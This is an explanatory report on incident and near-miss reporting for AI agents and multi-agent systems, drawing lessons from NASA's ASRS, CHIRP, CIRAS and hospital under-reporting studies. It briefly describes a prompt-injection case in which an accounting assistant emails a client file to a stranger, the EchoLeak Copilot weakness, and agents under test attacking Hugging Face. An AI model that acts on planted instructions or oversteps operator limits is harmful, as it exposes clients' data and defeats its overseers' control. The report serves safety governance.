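# Incident reporting and learning systems for AI failures and attacks involving multiple agents

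## What is an incident reporting system, and what does it count as a near miss?

An incident reporting system collects accounts of accidents and of events that nearly became accidents. People who saw or contributed to such an event send an account to an organisation, which compares it with others and warns anyone who might face the same problem. The best-known example is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has taken reports from people working in aviation since 1975. Nuclear plants, railways, hospitals and drug makers also have reporting systems. Researchers and governments are now trying to build equivalents for artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems increasingly take actions as well as answer questions, and a single event may involve several of them, sometimes belonging to different companies.

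*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), which drew on nine US industries, including dams and pesticides, found no agreed definition of an AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions still differed on whether harm must have occurred. Most policy definitions, including the European Union's, require it, while others also include events that could have caused harm.

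### From hazard to harm

Wei and Heim order events by how close they come to causing harm. In an imaginary example, an accounting firm buys an AI assistant that reads incoming mail, looks things up in client files and sends replies. The assistant sometimes acts on text in a stranger's message as though its owner had typed it. (Planting such text on purpose is called prompt injection.) This weakness is a hazard, meaning a standing condition that can lead to harm. While the assistant is only on its maker's test machines, it puts no client at risk.

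Then the firm connects the assistant to its real mailboxes. Nothing has happened yet, but strangers can now use the weakness to reach client files. Wei and Heim call this stage a "situation" and describe it as an incident waiting to happen. A plainer word for it is "exposure".

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, an outsider sends a message with planted text that asks for a client's tax return. The assistant replies with the file attached, but the message bounces because the outsider mistyped the return address. The assistant behaved as badly as it would have with a correct address. Two days later the outsider corrects the address and receives the tax return, and the firm has what Wei and Heim call a harm event.

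A near miss can end without harm through luck or because a safeguard worked. In Wei and Heim's example, an AI system produces a fake political video for a user, and social media platforms take it down before it spreads. Collecting such cases shows which safeguards work.

The definition of an incident that best suits AI agents is an event that caused harm or breached a limit set on a system. It includes an AI system getting out of the closed network where its operators are testing it, even if it damages nothing outside. In the accountants' case, the first attempt would already be an incident if the firm had forbidden the assistant to email client files to strangers, even though the message bounced. Wei and Heim use "incident" more broadly, so their counts include both near misses and harm events.

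The definitions leave a good deal of room for judgement about what "could have" caused harm. US guidance of October 2026 on "control incidents" (significant uninstructed agent actions that compromise limits set by the operator) includes a near-miss category. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a near miss must have carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming an incident. Counting is also difficult, for example when the same planted text reaches forty firms that use the same assistant and fails at thirty-nine. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeats of one failure make one incident or many.

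### Why anyone collects near misses

In health care, near misses are far more common than accidents. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues, which Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and 82% caused none. These percentages exclude unreported incidents. Another health care estimate they cite puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. Wei and Heim argue that if the proportions are similar in AI, near misses should be similarly useful there. It is hard to check whether they are similar because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, AI has no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses.

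The other reason is that witnesses survive. A mid-air collision usually kills the crews, but after a near collision both crews can describe what they saw, what they expected the other aircraft to do and why they turned late. Software is somewhat different, since a record of what a program did can survive a disaster if someone kept it. But that record won't show why the accountants gave the assistant access to every client file when it needed only a handful. A person has to explain that, and people talk more freely when no client is suing.

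### Reporting, disclosing, investigating, enforcing

Four activities tend to run together in discussions of AI incidents. The accountants' case keeps them apart.

| Activity | What sets it off | Who does it | In the accountants' case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting an incident or near miss | An event | Anyone who knows of it, to a body that collects such accounts | The firm's mail administrator describes the bounced message |
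| Disclosing a flaw | A discovery; no event is necessary | Testers, researchers or users, usually to the maker | A researcher tells the maker that the assistant acts on text in strangers' mail |
| Investigating | An event serious or puzzling enough to justify the work | The maker, the operator or an independent body | Someone reads the records and asks why the assistant complied and why nothing stopped the message |
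| Enforcing a rule | Evidence that someone broke the rule | A regulator or a court | A data protection authority fines the firm |

Longpre and colleagues, quoted by Wei and Heim, define a flaw as "conditions in a system that lead to undesirable effects or policy violations". This covers the hazard on the test machine and the same hazard once strangers can reach it. People notice an incident through its effects or near-effects, but they have to look for a flaw. EchoLeak, a real case similar to the imaginary one, was a weakness in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that could have let attackers extract confidential data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts that researchers reported the weakness and Microsoft then fixed it. A scheme that accepts only events would have excluded the researchers' finding.

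US aviation divides incident reporting, accident investigation and enforcement among different bodies, at least in part. NASA runs the reporting system and does not regulate airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and has no regulatory authority either. The Federal Aviation Administration handles enforcement, but it also runs several voluntary reporting programmes. Wei and Heim explain that this division is common because a scheme that invites people to describe their own mistakes will fail if they expect to be fined for them. Systems that pursue both learning and accountability are rare because the two aims call for opposite design choices.

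Industry draws the boundaries somewhat differently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reserves the term "incident reporting" for a formal notice to an authority, triggered by an event that meets set criteria. It calls the continuing exchange of findings among companies, researchers and governments "information sharing", and the work of containing an event and recovering from it "incident response". Under this scheme, most near misses belong in voluntary sharing. The Forum worries that broad legal triggers would bury the serious cases and make companies wary of volunteering anything. Its members, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, would have to file the mandatory reports, so they have a stake in which events require one. Voluntary sharing of near misses also has support from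 outside the industry, since Wei and Heim found that near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. They add, though, that near misses and harm events frequently go through the same channel, so a separate one is optional.

### Who must report, and who knows the reporter's name

Mandatory reporting is required by law or by another authority's order, and a company that fails to report may face penalties. It generally covers severe harm such as deaths and serious injuries. It can produce many reports. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, mandatory reports from device manufacturers make up 90% of the US drug regulator's central database. A legal duty also covers only the incidents its wording includes. Kesari, whose work on US data-breach laws Wei and Heim review, found that where states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report thefts in which the encryption key was also taken.

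Voluntary reporting can cover problems that the law doesn't require anyone to report, including near misses and flaws. Its weakness is that people may not bother to report them or may be afraid to.

An open report identifies the sender to everyone who receives it. The receiver of a confidential report knows who sent it and protects that identity, while the receiver of an anonymous report does not know who sent it. The difference between confidential and anonymous reports matters a great deal to someone trying to understand the event, but people ordinarily use the two words interchangeably. Published databases can also make the two kinds of report look the same, because a confidential scheme may remove names before it releases anything.

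Suppose the accountants' mail administrator writes: "The AI assistant tried to send a client's file to a stranger. The message bounced." An analyst will want to know which version of the assistant the firm was using, what the stranger's message contained and whether this had happened before. If the report is confidential, the analyst can call the administrator and ask, but if it is anonymous, the analyst has only those two sentences to work with. Wei and Heim cite work on medical reporting which found that anonymity can make follow-up difficult or impossible, and reports less reliable.

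With AI, the analyst may also need to call before the firm deletes its records. Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Anthropic kept the inputs and outputs of its models for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. An analyst who calls within a week can ask the firm to save any records it still has.

Confidential reporting requires the reporter to trust the receiver with a name that could leak. But Wei and Heim cite evidence that even anonymous reporters worry about reprisals, when nobody else knows they reported. They think anonymity is better justified when the aim is to hold a company to account and the reporter had no part in the event. When the aim is to learn from people who did have a part, being able to call the reporter back is very useful.

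### Agents and the records they leave

The accountants' assistant is a simple agent, an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools to reach a goal. A tool may be a web browser, a programming environment, a mailbox or a bank account. Ordinary code around the AI model, known as scaffolding, passes it inputs and carries out the actions it selects. An agent's transcript is the stored record of its inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and outputs. Ezell and colleagues call much the same thing an activity log, and recommend that companies keep complete logs for investigators and put redacted versions in the reports.

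From public information about EchoLeak, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to separate the hidden commands from its user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two faults may need different repairs. The agent's transcript could help to decide between them, although the reasoning an agent writes out does not always match the process that produced its actions.

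A multi-agent system has two or more agents that pass work or messages to one another, and a multi-agent incident is one that the actions or messages of at least two agents helped cause. Suppose that a year later, the accountants from the earlier example use two agents. One reads mail from suppliers and records any new bank details, and the other pays invoices using the details on record. A supplier writes that its account will change next month. The first agent records the new details, the second pays today's invoice into an account that does not exist yet, and the bank returns the money. This is a near miss. Both agents did what their instructions required, but nobody had told either of them that bank details have a start date.

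In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) describe this general pattern, in which an incident can arise from the interaction between components that each perform as expected. In larger systems, a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, chooses which other agents to call during the work, so the combination that failed may never have been tested. Pustozerova and colleagues conclude that a report has to cover the whole sequence of steps, including who handed what to whom. At the accountants' firm this is at least possible, because one company holds both transcripts and can compare them.

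Attribution, which means establishing which agent, operator or attacker an action came from, is much harder across companies. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see the attack, but according to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as responsible and ask it to intervene. Attribution became possible only when the two companies' investigations connected. Human attackers pose the same problem, as the paper notes, but agents make it more pressing because they act at machine speed on many outside systems, sometimes when no operator intends any harm.

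The evidence in such cases is normally scattered. Each organisation logs its own agents, and without shared infrastructure nobody can join the records across organisations, a failure that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a broken attribution chain. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping evidence in multi-agent systems, notes that the parties that write the records are also the ones under suspicion. Separate transcripts are not enough even when one investigator has them all. In the controlled tests of *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026), agent systems' ordinary records gave an uneven, local view of events, and adding evidence that linked one agent's step to the next restored much of the causal chain.

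The two difficulties make each other worse. If an outside payroll company ran the accountants' payment agent, each firm would hold one transcript, showing an agent following its instructions. A reporting system depends on somebody noticing that something went wrong, and neither firm would have much reason to send in a report.

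## How does a confidential scheme collect, de-identify and use a report?

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the industry had no system for passing such a warning to pilots at other airlines.

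The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of that accident. Its purpose is to share what one crew has learned with everyone who might make the same mistake. Crews must first be willing to report, and most of the system's rules exist for that reason.

### Why NASA receives the reports

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, first tried to collect reports itself. In spring 1975 it launched a voluntary programme, promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them, and offered to waive discipline in all but serious cases. Writing as director of ASRS, Reynard recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation soon showed misgivings about giving sensitive details to the body that enforced the rules.

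The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no enforcement role, to take over. NASA had reason to accept because the reports would give its aviation researchers a steady supply of evidence on human error. ASRS began operating on 15 April 1976.

NASA's independence is limited because the FAA pays to run ASRS, although NASA pays the director itself. Slides by NASA (2016) link that arrangement to independence and confidentiality. The contract for processing reports costs about $3 million a year, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House budget office. An advisory committee drawn from across aviation, including the FAA and the accident investigators of the National Transportation Safety Board, meets periodically to check that the system is working.

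### From the cockpit to the database

NASA's *Expect the Unexpected* (2026), the June issue of its monthly bulletin CALLBACK, includes a report from the first officer of an MD-11, a large three-engined jet. The crew had received an automated request to let the autopilot land the aircraft as a routine exercise. At about 20 to 30 feet, the autopilot raised the nose normally, then pushed it down before the wheels touched, and disconnected. The first officer took over, the aircraft bounced, and the crew climbed away and landed by hand on the second attempt. They found no damage. The first officer did not think the aircraft had exceeded any limits but reported the event anyway.

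A report like this can reach NASA in two ways. The pilot can fill in a form, usually on the ASRS website, which takes about half an hour, or the airline can forward a report that its staff have already filed internally. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators each have a separate form. NASA expects up to 126,000 ASRS reports a year, with 107,100 forwarded by airlines, 18,660 submitted through the website and 240 sent on paper.

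In about 85% of cases, the employer has the report before NASA does. For most reporters, ASRS adds protection from the FAA and a way to warn people at other companies.

At the end of 2023, two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They first pick out reports of accidents and crimes, which ASRS does not protect. Under the FAA's advisory circular on the scheme, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, with the reporter's name still on them. In Reynard's time, ASRS told these reporters where their reports had gone and why they had lost their protection.

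The analysts sort the remaining reports by subject and urgency, and combine reports about the same event into one record. If the MD-11's captain had also filed a report, the record would contain two accounts of the same landing. Analysts matched about 20% of reports in this way, according to slides by NASA (2013). The matching has to happen before flight numbers and names are removed, since it would be much harder without them.

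An analyst who finds something unclear can telephone the reporter. In the MD-11 case, the analyst might ask whether the crew had seen the autopilot do this before. But as Reynard explains, the ASRS mandate prohibits staff from contacting anyone else to confirm or refute a report, and they have no resources to investigate. The aircraft's flight recorder might show exactly how far the nose dropped, but ASRS would not ask the airline for the data. Its database therefore records what people said happened, and NASA warns readers that it does not verify the reports.

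De-identification takes place in stages. The table combines the FAA's circular with the accounts by Reynard and NASA.

| What analysts remove | When | What becomes of it |
|---|---|---|
| The identification strip at the top of the form, with the reporter's name, address and NASA's date stamp | After the analysis and any telephone call | NASA sends it back to the reporter as proof of filing and keeps no copy |
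| Names of other people and of companies; names and numbers of aircraft | Before the record enters the database | Analysts replace them with neutral substitutes |
| Other details that could point to someone indirectly, sometimes including the airport and runway | Before the record enters the database | Analysts delete or mask them, for example with "ZZZ" for an airport |
| The original report, on paper and in electronic form | After the coded record passes its final check | NASA destroys it |

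The circular requires NASA to do this in a timely manner but sets no number of days. Once NASA has returned the strip, nobody there can find out who sent the report, so the confidential report has become an anonymous one. NASA gets the main advantage of each kind, but it can telephone the reporter only for a short time, and a researcher who notices something odd in the record two years later cannot call to ask about it.

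Analysts also have to judge how much detail a lesson needs. The published MD-11 account masks the airport and runway but keeps the aircraft type, because a warning about an autopilot is of little use without it. In the same issue, a captain's account of losing navigation guidance while descending towards high ground at Aspen keeps the airport's name, presumably because the lesson is about that approach. A colleague might still recognise either event. De-identification makes it hard for a stranger or a regulator to find the reporter, but it protects less well against people who were there.

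The analysts then write a synopsis and add codes from a fixed vocabulary so that others can find the record. According to Reynard, analysts often cannot tell from the report alone what caused an event, so they label factors as "enabling" or "associated" instead. They also code the "recovery" factors, which explain why the event did not become an accident. The MD-11 first officer, for example, credited the crew's training in handling bounced landings. A crash investigation might never find such a factor, because the recovery failed or never began.

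A second reviewer checks the coding before the record goes into the public database. ASRS puts every report into a broad category, but analysts selected only about 7% for the online database, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) said in 2018. Choosing them is difficult, and Reynard admits that his staff could not define a "trivial" report, because several reports that each looked trivial sometimes pointed to a serious problem together.

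### What comes out

Analysts can raise an alert about an urgent hazard at any stage from the first reading of a report to the telephone call, without waiting for the full process to finish. They remove the identifying details, then send the alert to an organisation that can fix the problem. The most urgent alerts are called Alert Bulletins, and less urgent ones are called For Your Information notices. Staff also discuss selected alerts with the FAA in a monthly teleconference.

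A 2023 notice concerned a navigation beacon where aircraft sometimes circle while they wait. An FAA office replied that the pilots' and controllers' charts gave different directions for the circling pattern, and that it expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October. A pilot and a controller could each have followed their own chart correctly and still disagreed about where the aircraft would turn. The accountants' two payment agents had much the same problem. After another notice, Los Angeles airport agreed to repaint and enlarge a marking that was hard to see in bad weather.

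Other output is for people who want to learn from past events. CALLBACK prints excerpts in the reporters' own words, and NASA counts over 1.5 million reads a year. Anyone can search the online database, and ASRS staff also run searches on request, most often for the FAA, airlines and accident investigators.

ASRS received about 400 reports a month at first. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA, and the total has passed 2.3 million. Two 2026 issues of CALLBACK give slightly lower monthly counts, 8,846 for February and 9,881 for April. Pilots at airlines and air taxi companies sent half of the April reports, while mechanics sent 281. These counts don't directly measure how often things go wrong.

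In April 2026 ASRS issued 52 alerts, or about one for every 190 reports. In its first quarter, 50 years earlier, it issued 130 alerts from 1,464 reports, or about one for every 11, according to the summary of its first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. It is unclear from these figures alone whether recent reports contain fewer new hazards, repeat known ones more often or each get less attention.

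### What the FAA waives, and what it doesn't

A pilot who drifts above an assigned altitude may have broken a federal rule even if no other aircraft was near. Reporting the deviation to NASA gives the pilot two protections. Reynard calls them use immunity, which restricts what the FAA can do with the report, and transactional immunity, which spares the pilot a penalty.

Federal regulations have provided use immunity since 1979. The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from it, in any enforcement action unless the information concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA has also agreed not to ask NASA for reports or anything else that might reveal who was involved. But it can still act on evidence of the altitude error that comes from a controller or radar.

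If it does, the pilot can produce the returned identification strip as proof of having reported. The FAA will then impose neither a fine nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate, as long as the case meets all four of these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- No FAA enforcement action has found that the pilot committed a violation in the five years before the event.
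- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The FAA may still formally find that the pilot broke the rule, which would rule out another waiver for the next five years.

The ten-day limit used to be stricter. Pilots often first heard of a possible violation when an inspector telephoned several weeks after the flight, too late to file. Some FAA officials granted the waiver anyway. AOPA reported in 2013 that a revised circular had made this official by allowing the ten days to run from when the pilot knew or should have known of the violation.

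The penalty waiver has a weaker legal footing than use immunity. It appears in an advisory circular, and the FAA states there that the circular's contents do not have the force of law. The waiver is also a promise by the FAA alone, and the circular does not stop an airline from disciplining its own staff.

The FAA's original 1975 waiver was more generous. It covered other people involved in an incident as well as the reporter, and its main exclusions were accidents, crimes, recklessness, wilful misconduct and gross negligence. After a period of controversy, the FAA introduced narrower terms for ASRS in July 1979, which the scheme's industry advisers accepted. Reynard reports general agreement that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both it and the programme. He also thinks that a successful scheme could conceivably start without any waiver of penalties, but that use immunity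 is essential. This is an experienced operator's opinion. ASRS has always had both protections, so its history is no evidence of how a scheme would do without one.

### Three other designs

In 1982, Britain started the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), which was based on ASRS. CHIRP is now an independent charity with its own trustees. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) and the maritime industry fund it, but CHIRP says donors have no part in its strategic or operational decisions.

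The CAA's *What is the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme* directs people to CHIRP if they feel unable to take a safety concern to their employer or to the CAA itself. These reporters usually want the problem fixed, not just acknowledged, so CHIRP acts as a go-between. It takes a concern to an outside organisation only if the reporter agrees, and it removes the identifying details first, as CHIRP's *Aviation Programme* explains. Boards of specialists in air transport, private flying, cabin work and drones read the de-identified reports and suggest how to resolve the problems.

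Once CHIRP has resolved a report, it tells the reporter and deletes their name and contact details. According to CHIRP's *What we do*, staff cannot contact the reporter after that, but the reporter can contact them by quoting a reference number. CHIRP keeps the reporter's name for longer than ASRS, which keeps it only until its own analysis ends, because CHIRP has to relay questions and answers while the case is open.

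CIRAS, the Confidential Incident Reporting and Analysis System, has served British railways since 1996 and now covers other transport too. Companies join as members. When a worker raises a concern, CIRAS sends a report to the company responsible, which investigates and sends back a reply for the worker. CIRAS also relays any questions from the company and the worker's answers. According to CIRAS's *What is confidentiality and why is it important*, only its analysts know who the worker is. The company responsible may be a client or contractor rather than the worker's employer, which is useful on a railway because several firms may work on the same stretch of track.

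This arrangement gets concerns to people who can act on them, but it makes de-identification harder. Suppose a signalling technician complains that one depot always sends a single person to a dangerous junction at night. If only one technician ever does that job, the company will know who complained. CIRAS leaves out details that could reveal the reporter, but some concerns can be too closely tied to one person for a confidential scheme to handle. CIRAS's *In complete confidence* explains that in those cases it advises the reporter on where else to take the concern.

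CIRAS belongs to the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body, so its independence depends on how it is governed. *Mitigating safety risk through confidential reporting* (Langer, Miles and Morris, 2017) describes an oversight committee with an independent chair and members from trade unions, member companies and independent experts. In 2015 Network Rail, which manages Britain's main rail lines, decided to require its subcontractors to subscribe to CIRAS, though workers still decide whether to report. Membership grew to well over a thousand.

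The US railways' Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) is closer to ASRS. NASA receives the reports on behalf of the Federal Railroad Administration, the rail regulator. C3RS differs from ASRS mainly in how it protects reporters. The regulator signs agreements with individual railway companies, and NASA describes reporters as protected from fines, action against their certificates and action by their employers. The company has to agree to this protection because an engineer who passes a stop signal may fear the employer's disciplinary process at least as much as a federal fine.

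C3RS is far smaller than ASRS, with about 4,000 reports expected a year, none of them through employers. NASA puts the cost of processing at about $3 million a year for each scheme, or roughly $750 for a C3RS report and $24 for an ASRS report. NASA does not break down the difference, but a scheme needs trained staff and secure systems even when few people use it. The ASRS cost per report is therefore probably a poor basis for budgeting a new scheme modelled on ASRS.

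### What has to be in place

All four schemes put someone without the power to punish between the reporter and those who have it. The best evidence that this separation matters is the FAA's own 1975 programme, which offered a promise and a waiver but still failed to win people's confidence. That evidence is limited because the programme lasted only about a year before NASA took over. However, AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes a passage in which the FAA itself accepted that its enforcement role would discourage people from "trusting and using the new program".

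The receiver must also know the reporter's identity for long enough to ask questions, and protect it afterwards. Without a name, CIRAS could not deliver a company's reply. But if a scheme keeps names forever, a leak or court order could expose any reporter. ASRS deals with this risk by destroying the identifying information. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had never breached ASRS confidentiality. The FAA is a partner in the scheme, but pilots, cabin crew, controllers and others together send over 100,000 reports a year, which is some support for its claim.

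Protection needs limits that the public and the regulator can accept. A scheme that shielded a drunk pilot or hid the cause of a crash would soon lose political support. But the exclusions remove protection when the consequences are most serious. A person who is unsure whether an event counts as an accident has a reason to say nothing, so reporters need clear definitions as much as analysts do.

People also stop reporting if they never see a result, which Reynard regarded as a certainty. In his time, ASRS sent every reporter a letter of thanks, two blank forms and the latest CALLBACK along with the returned strip. Analysts added a personal note where they could. That would be hard to keep up at 10,000 reports a month. CHIRP and CIRAS go further and tell each reporter what became of their concern, which is easier with fewer reports.

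Finally, a report changes something only if someone outside the scheme acts on it. ASRS can tell an airport that a runway marking is confusing, but it cannot make the airport repaint it. According to Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, ASRS does not monitor whether anyone takes corrective action, because people may become less willing to report if they think ASRS has taken sides. CIRAS asks the company for a response, but it has no regulatory powers either.

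## How much do such schemes miss, and do they make anything safer?

ASRS can count only the events people report, so it can't measure how many it misses. Hospitals allow a better test because staff keep notes on every patient, whether or not anyone files an incident report. Researchers can read the notes, list what went wrong and see how much of it staff reported.

### Checking reports against patient records

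Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, compared a large English hospital's incident reports with its patients' notes. They sampled 1,006 admissions from the first five months of 2004. Nurses screened each patient's notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre, and doctors examined the notes that had at least one. The researchers then searched the incident reports for the same patients.

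The two sources together contained 324 incidents. Of these, 303 appeared in the notes and 54 in the reports, with 33 in both. Staff were less likely to report incidents that harmed a patient. They reported only 6 of the 136 harmful incidents, while the notes contained all 136. The 21 incidents that appeared only in reports were minor. These figures come from a single hospital, but it sent many reports to the national database, so its staff were probably not unusually reluctant to report incidents.

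*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) found an even lower share at three American hospitals, chosen from those with strong safety programmes. Reviewers searched 795 patient records for "triggers", such as the use of an antidote, and then checked whether treatment had harmed the patient. They found 354 cases of harm. An automated search of the codes that hospitals assign when patients leave found 35, and the hospitals' own reporting systems contained four. According to a breakdown in American Medical News (2011), the reporting systems missed all the deaths and all 14 cases in which a patient needed life-saving treatment.

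Classen and colleagues counted all physical harm from medical care, preventable or not. A nurse who sees a familiar side effect may not think anything has gone wrong, so these figures do not mean that staff concealed nearly every mistake.

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) examined 293 cases of harm in a national sample of hospital patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, and asked hospitals why events went unreported. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) found that staff had reported 40 of the cases, or 14%, and only 2 of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability.

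Administrators thought that staff had probably not seen anything to report in 62% of the events, often because nobody had made a visible error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were of a kind that staff normally did report. Staff reported every fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters. All 34 hospitals where the inspectors interviewed administrators expected staff to report any harm, but none had a list of the events this covered.

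Some schemes miss much less. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. At least ten sources besides the main one contribute reports. A bird strike is also hard to miss and seldom the pilot's fault, which probably helps. It is much harder to notice that an agent has recorded the wrong bank details, so that mistake may go unreported as easily as a catheter infection.

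### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Suppose the accountants' staff report ten problems with their assistant in January and twenty in June. The assistant may have become less reliable, staff may have learned what to report at a training session in May, or the assistant may now handle twice as many messages. Ten of the administrators HHS OIG interviewed said their own data could be hard to interpret because, for example, a rise in reports could mean more events or better reporting.

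A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of chances to fail, such as messages handled or patients treated. The people who run a reporting scheme usually know neither number, and they would have to get the denominator from somebody else. Even then, dividing reports by messages gives only the number of reports per message. To turn that into a failure rate, an analyst would also need to know what share of failures people report, which differs between workplaces and over time.

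*Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* found that fear of punishment, heavy workloads and a lack of feedback discouraged staff from reporting. A hospital that stops punishing staff may therefore receive more reports even if its care is no worse.

National totals have the same weakness. *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?* gives 8,383 reported incidents at English general practices in the year to September 2017, or about one per practice, which is too few to plausibly include everything that went wrong. The health care regulator treats willingness to report as one sign of a safe practice, so a higher count can be good news. But Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) point out in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety* that regulators have also used the national data to assess how safe hospitals are.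 If a regulator took a high count as a bad sign, a hospital could improve its standing by discouraging reports.

Uneven reporting can also send money to the wrong problem. Administrators told HHS OIG they worried about spending too much on preventing falls, which are sudden and easy to see, and too little on preventing harm that develops slowly, such as blood clots.

### Estimating what nobody reported

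Capture-recapture, a method best known for counting wild animals, gives a rough estimate of a total from two incomplete lists. Suppose many firms use the accountants' assistant, and their staff report 40 events in a year. Software that monitors the assistant finds 30 events, and 6 of these are among the 40 that staff reported. Staff therefore reported 6 out of 30, or one fifth, of the events that the software found. If they also reported one fifth of all events, the total is:

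40 × 30 / 6 = 200

The two lists contain 64 different events, so on this estimate another 136 escaped both.

Small changes in the overlap change the total a lot. It would be 240 with five matches and about 171 with seven. As at ASRS, someone also has to match accounts of the same event before removing the identifying details.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes staff are equally likely to report an event whether or not the software finds it. This is wrong if serious events are easier for both people and software to notice. The table divides the same 40 reports and 30 software findings by severity.

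| Events | Reported by staff | Found by software | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 × 8 / 4 = 16 |
| Minor | 32 | 22 | 2 | 32 × 22 / 2 = 352 |
| All together | 40 | 30 | 6 | 40 × 30 / 6 = 200 |

The separate estimates add up to 368, far more than 200. Serious events are rare in this example but account for four of the six matches, so reporting of minor events, which make up most of the total, looks more complete than it is.

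Disease surveillance has the same difficulty. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* notes that severe cases are more likely to reach the authorities, and that the estimated total is too small when cases on one list are more likely to be on the other. Lists can also overlap because the people who keep them talk to each other. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* notes that a doctor in Norway who examines someone killed at work has probably heard about the accident from the authorities. It also cites the view that researchers cannot directly test whether two sources are independent.

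The formula can also overestimate the total. With Sari and colleagues' figures, it gives about 496 incidents (303 × 54 / 33). Estimating harmful and harmless incidents separately gives 136 and about 297, or 433 in all. The single estimate is higher because harmful incidents were more likely than harmless ones to appear in the notes but less likely to appear in reports.

An organisation could use this method for AI agents by having people review a random sample of all transcripts, whether or not anyone had reported a problem in them. The reviewers might still overlook some kinds of failure more than others.

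### Does every accident have a fixed number of near misses?

Another shortcut is to count near misses and infer the number of accidents. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers later drew this as a pyramid. Many concluded that reducing the small events at the base would reduce serious injuries in proportion.

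Fred Manuele, a safety engineer and one of Heinrich's main critics, could not find the records behind the ratio. He also showed that Heinrich's account of his data changed between editions of his book. Manuele pointed to American insurance figures in which small injury claims fell much faster than large ones, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio.

The ratio should also vary with the hazard. Tripping on a carpet rarely kills anyone but touching a high-voltage cable often does, so a company could fix every loose carpet without preventing any electrocutions.

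The ratio of harmless to harmful incidents also depends on how they are counted. At the hospital that Sari and colleagues studied, staff reported 48 harmless incidents and 6 harmful ones, a ratio of eight to one. Adding incidents found in patients' notes brought the totals to 188 and 136, or about 1.4 to one. Neither is likely to be the true ratio, since staff have little reason to record a mistake in a patient's notes if it caused no harm. The same caution applies to the estimate, cited by Wei and Heim, of up to 300 near misses for each harmful event in health care.

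Near misses can be useful even if there is no fixed ratio between them and accidents. The United crew's escape near Dulles was a valuable warning about one confusing clearance, and would have been just as valuable if no other crew had ever made the same mistake.

### When a near miss looks like proof of safety

A near miss can also make people less careful. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments published in 2008. In one, participants read about the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. Participants judged the manager about as favourably when the mission escaped failure by luck as when it succeeded, and more favourably than when it failed.

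In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through weather that might wreck it. Some learned that the rover had already come through similar weather undamaged. They had the same information about the odds of damage as everyone else, but they were more willing to drive on because the earlier escapes made the risk feel smaller.

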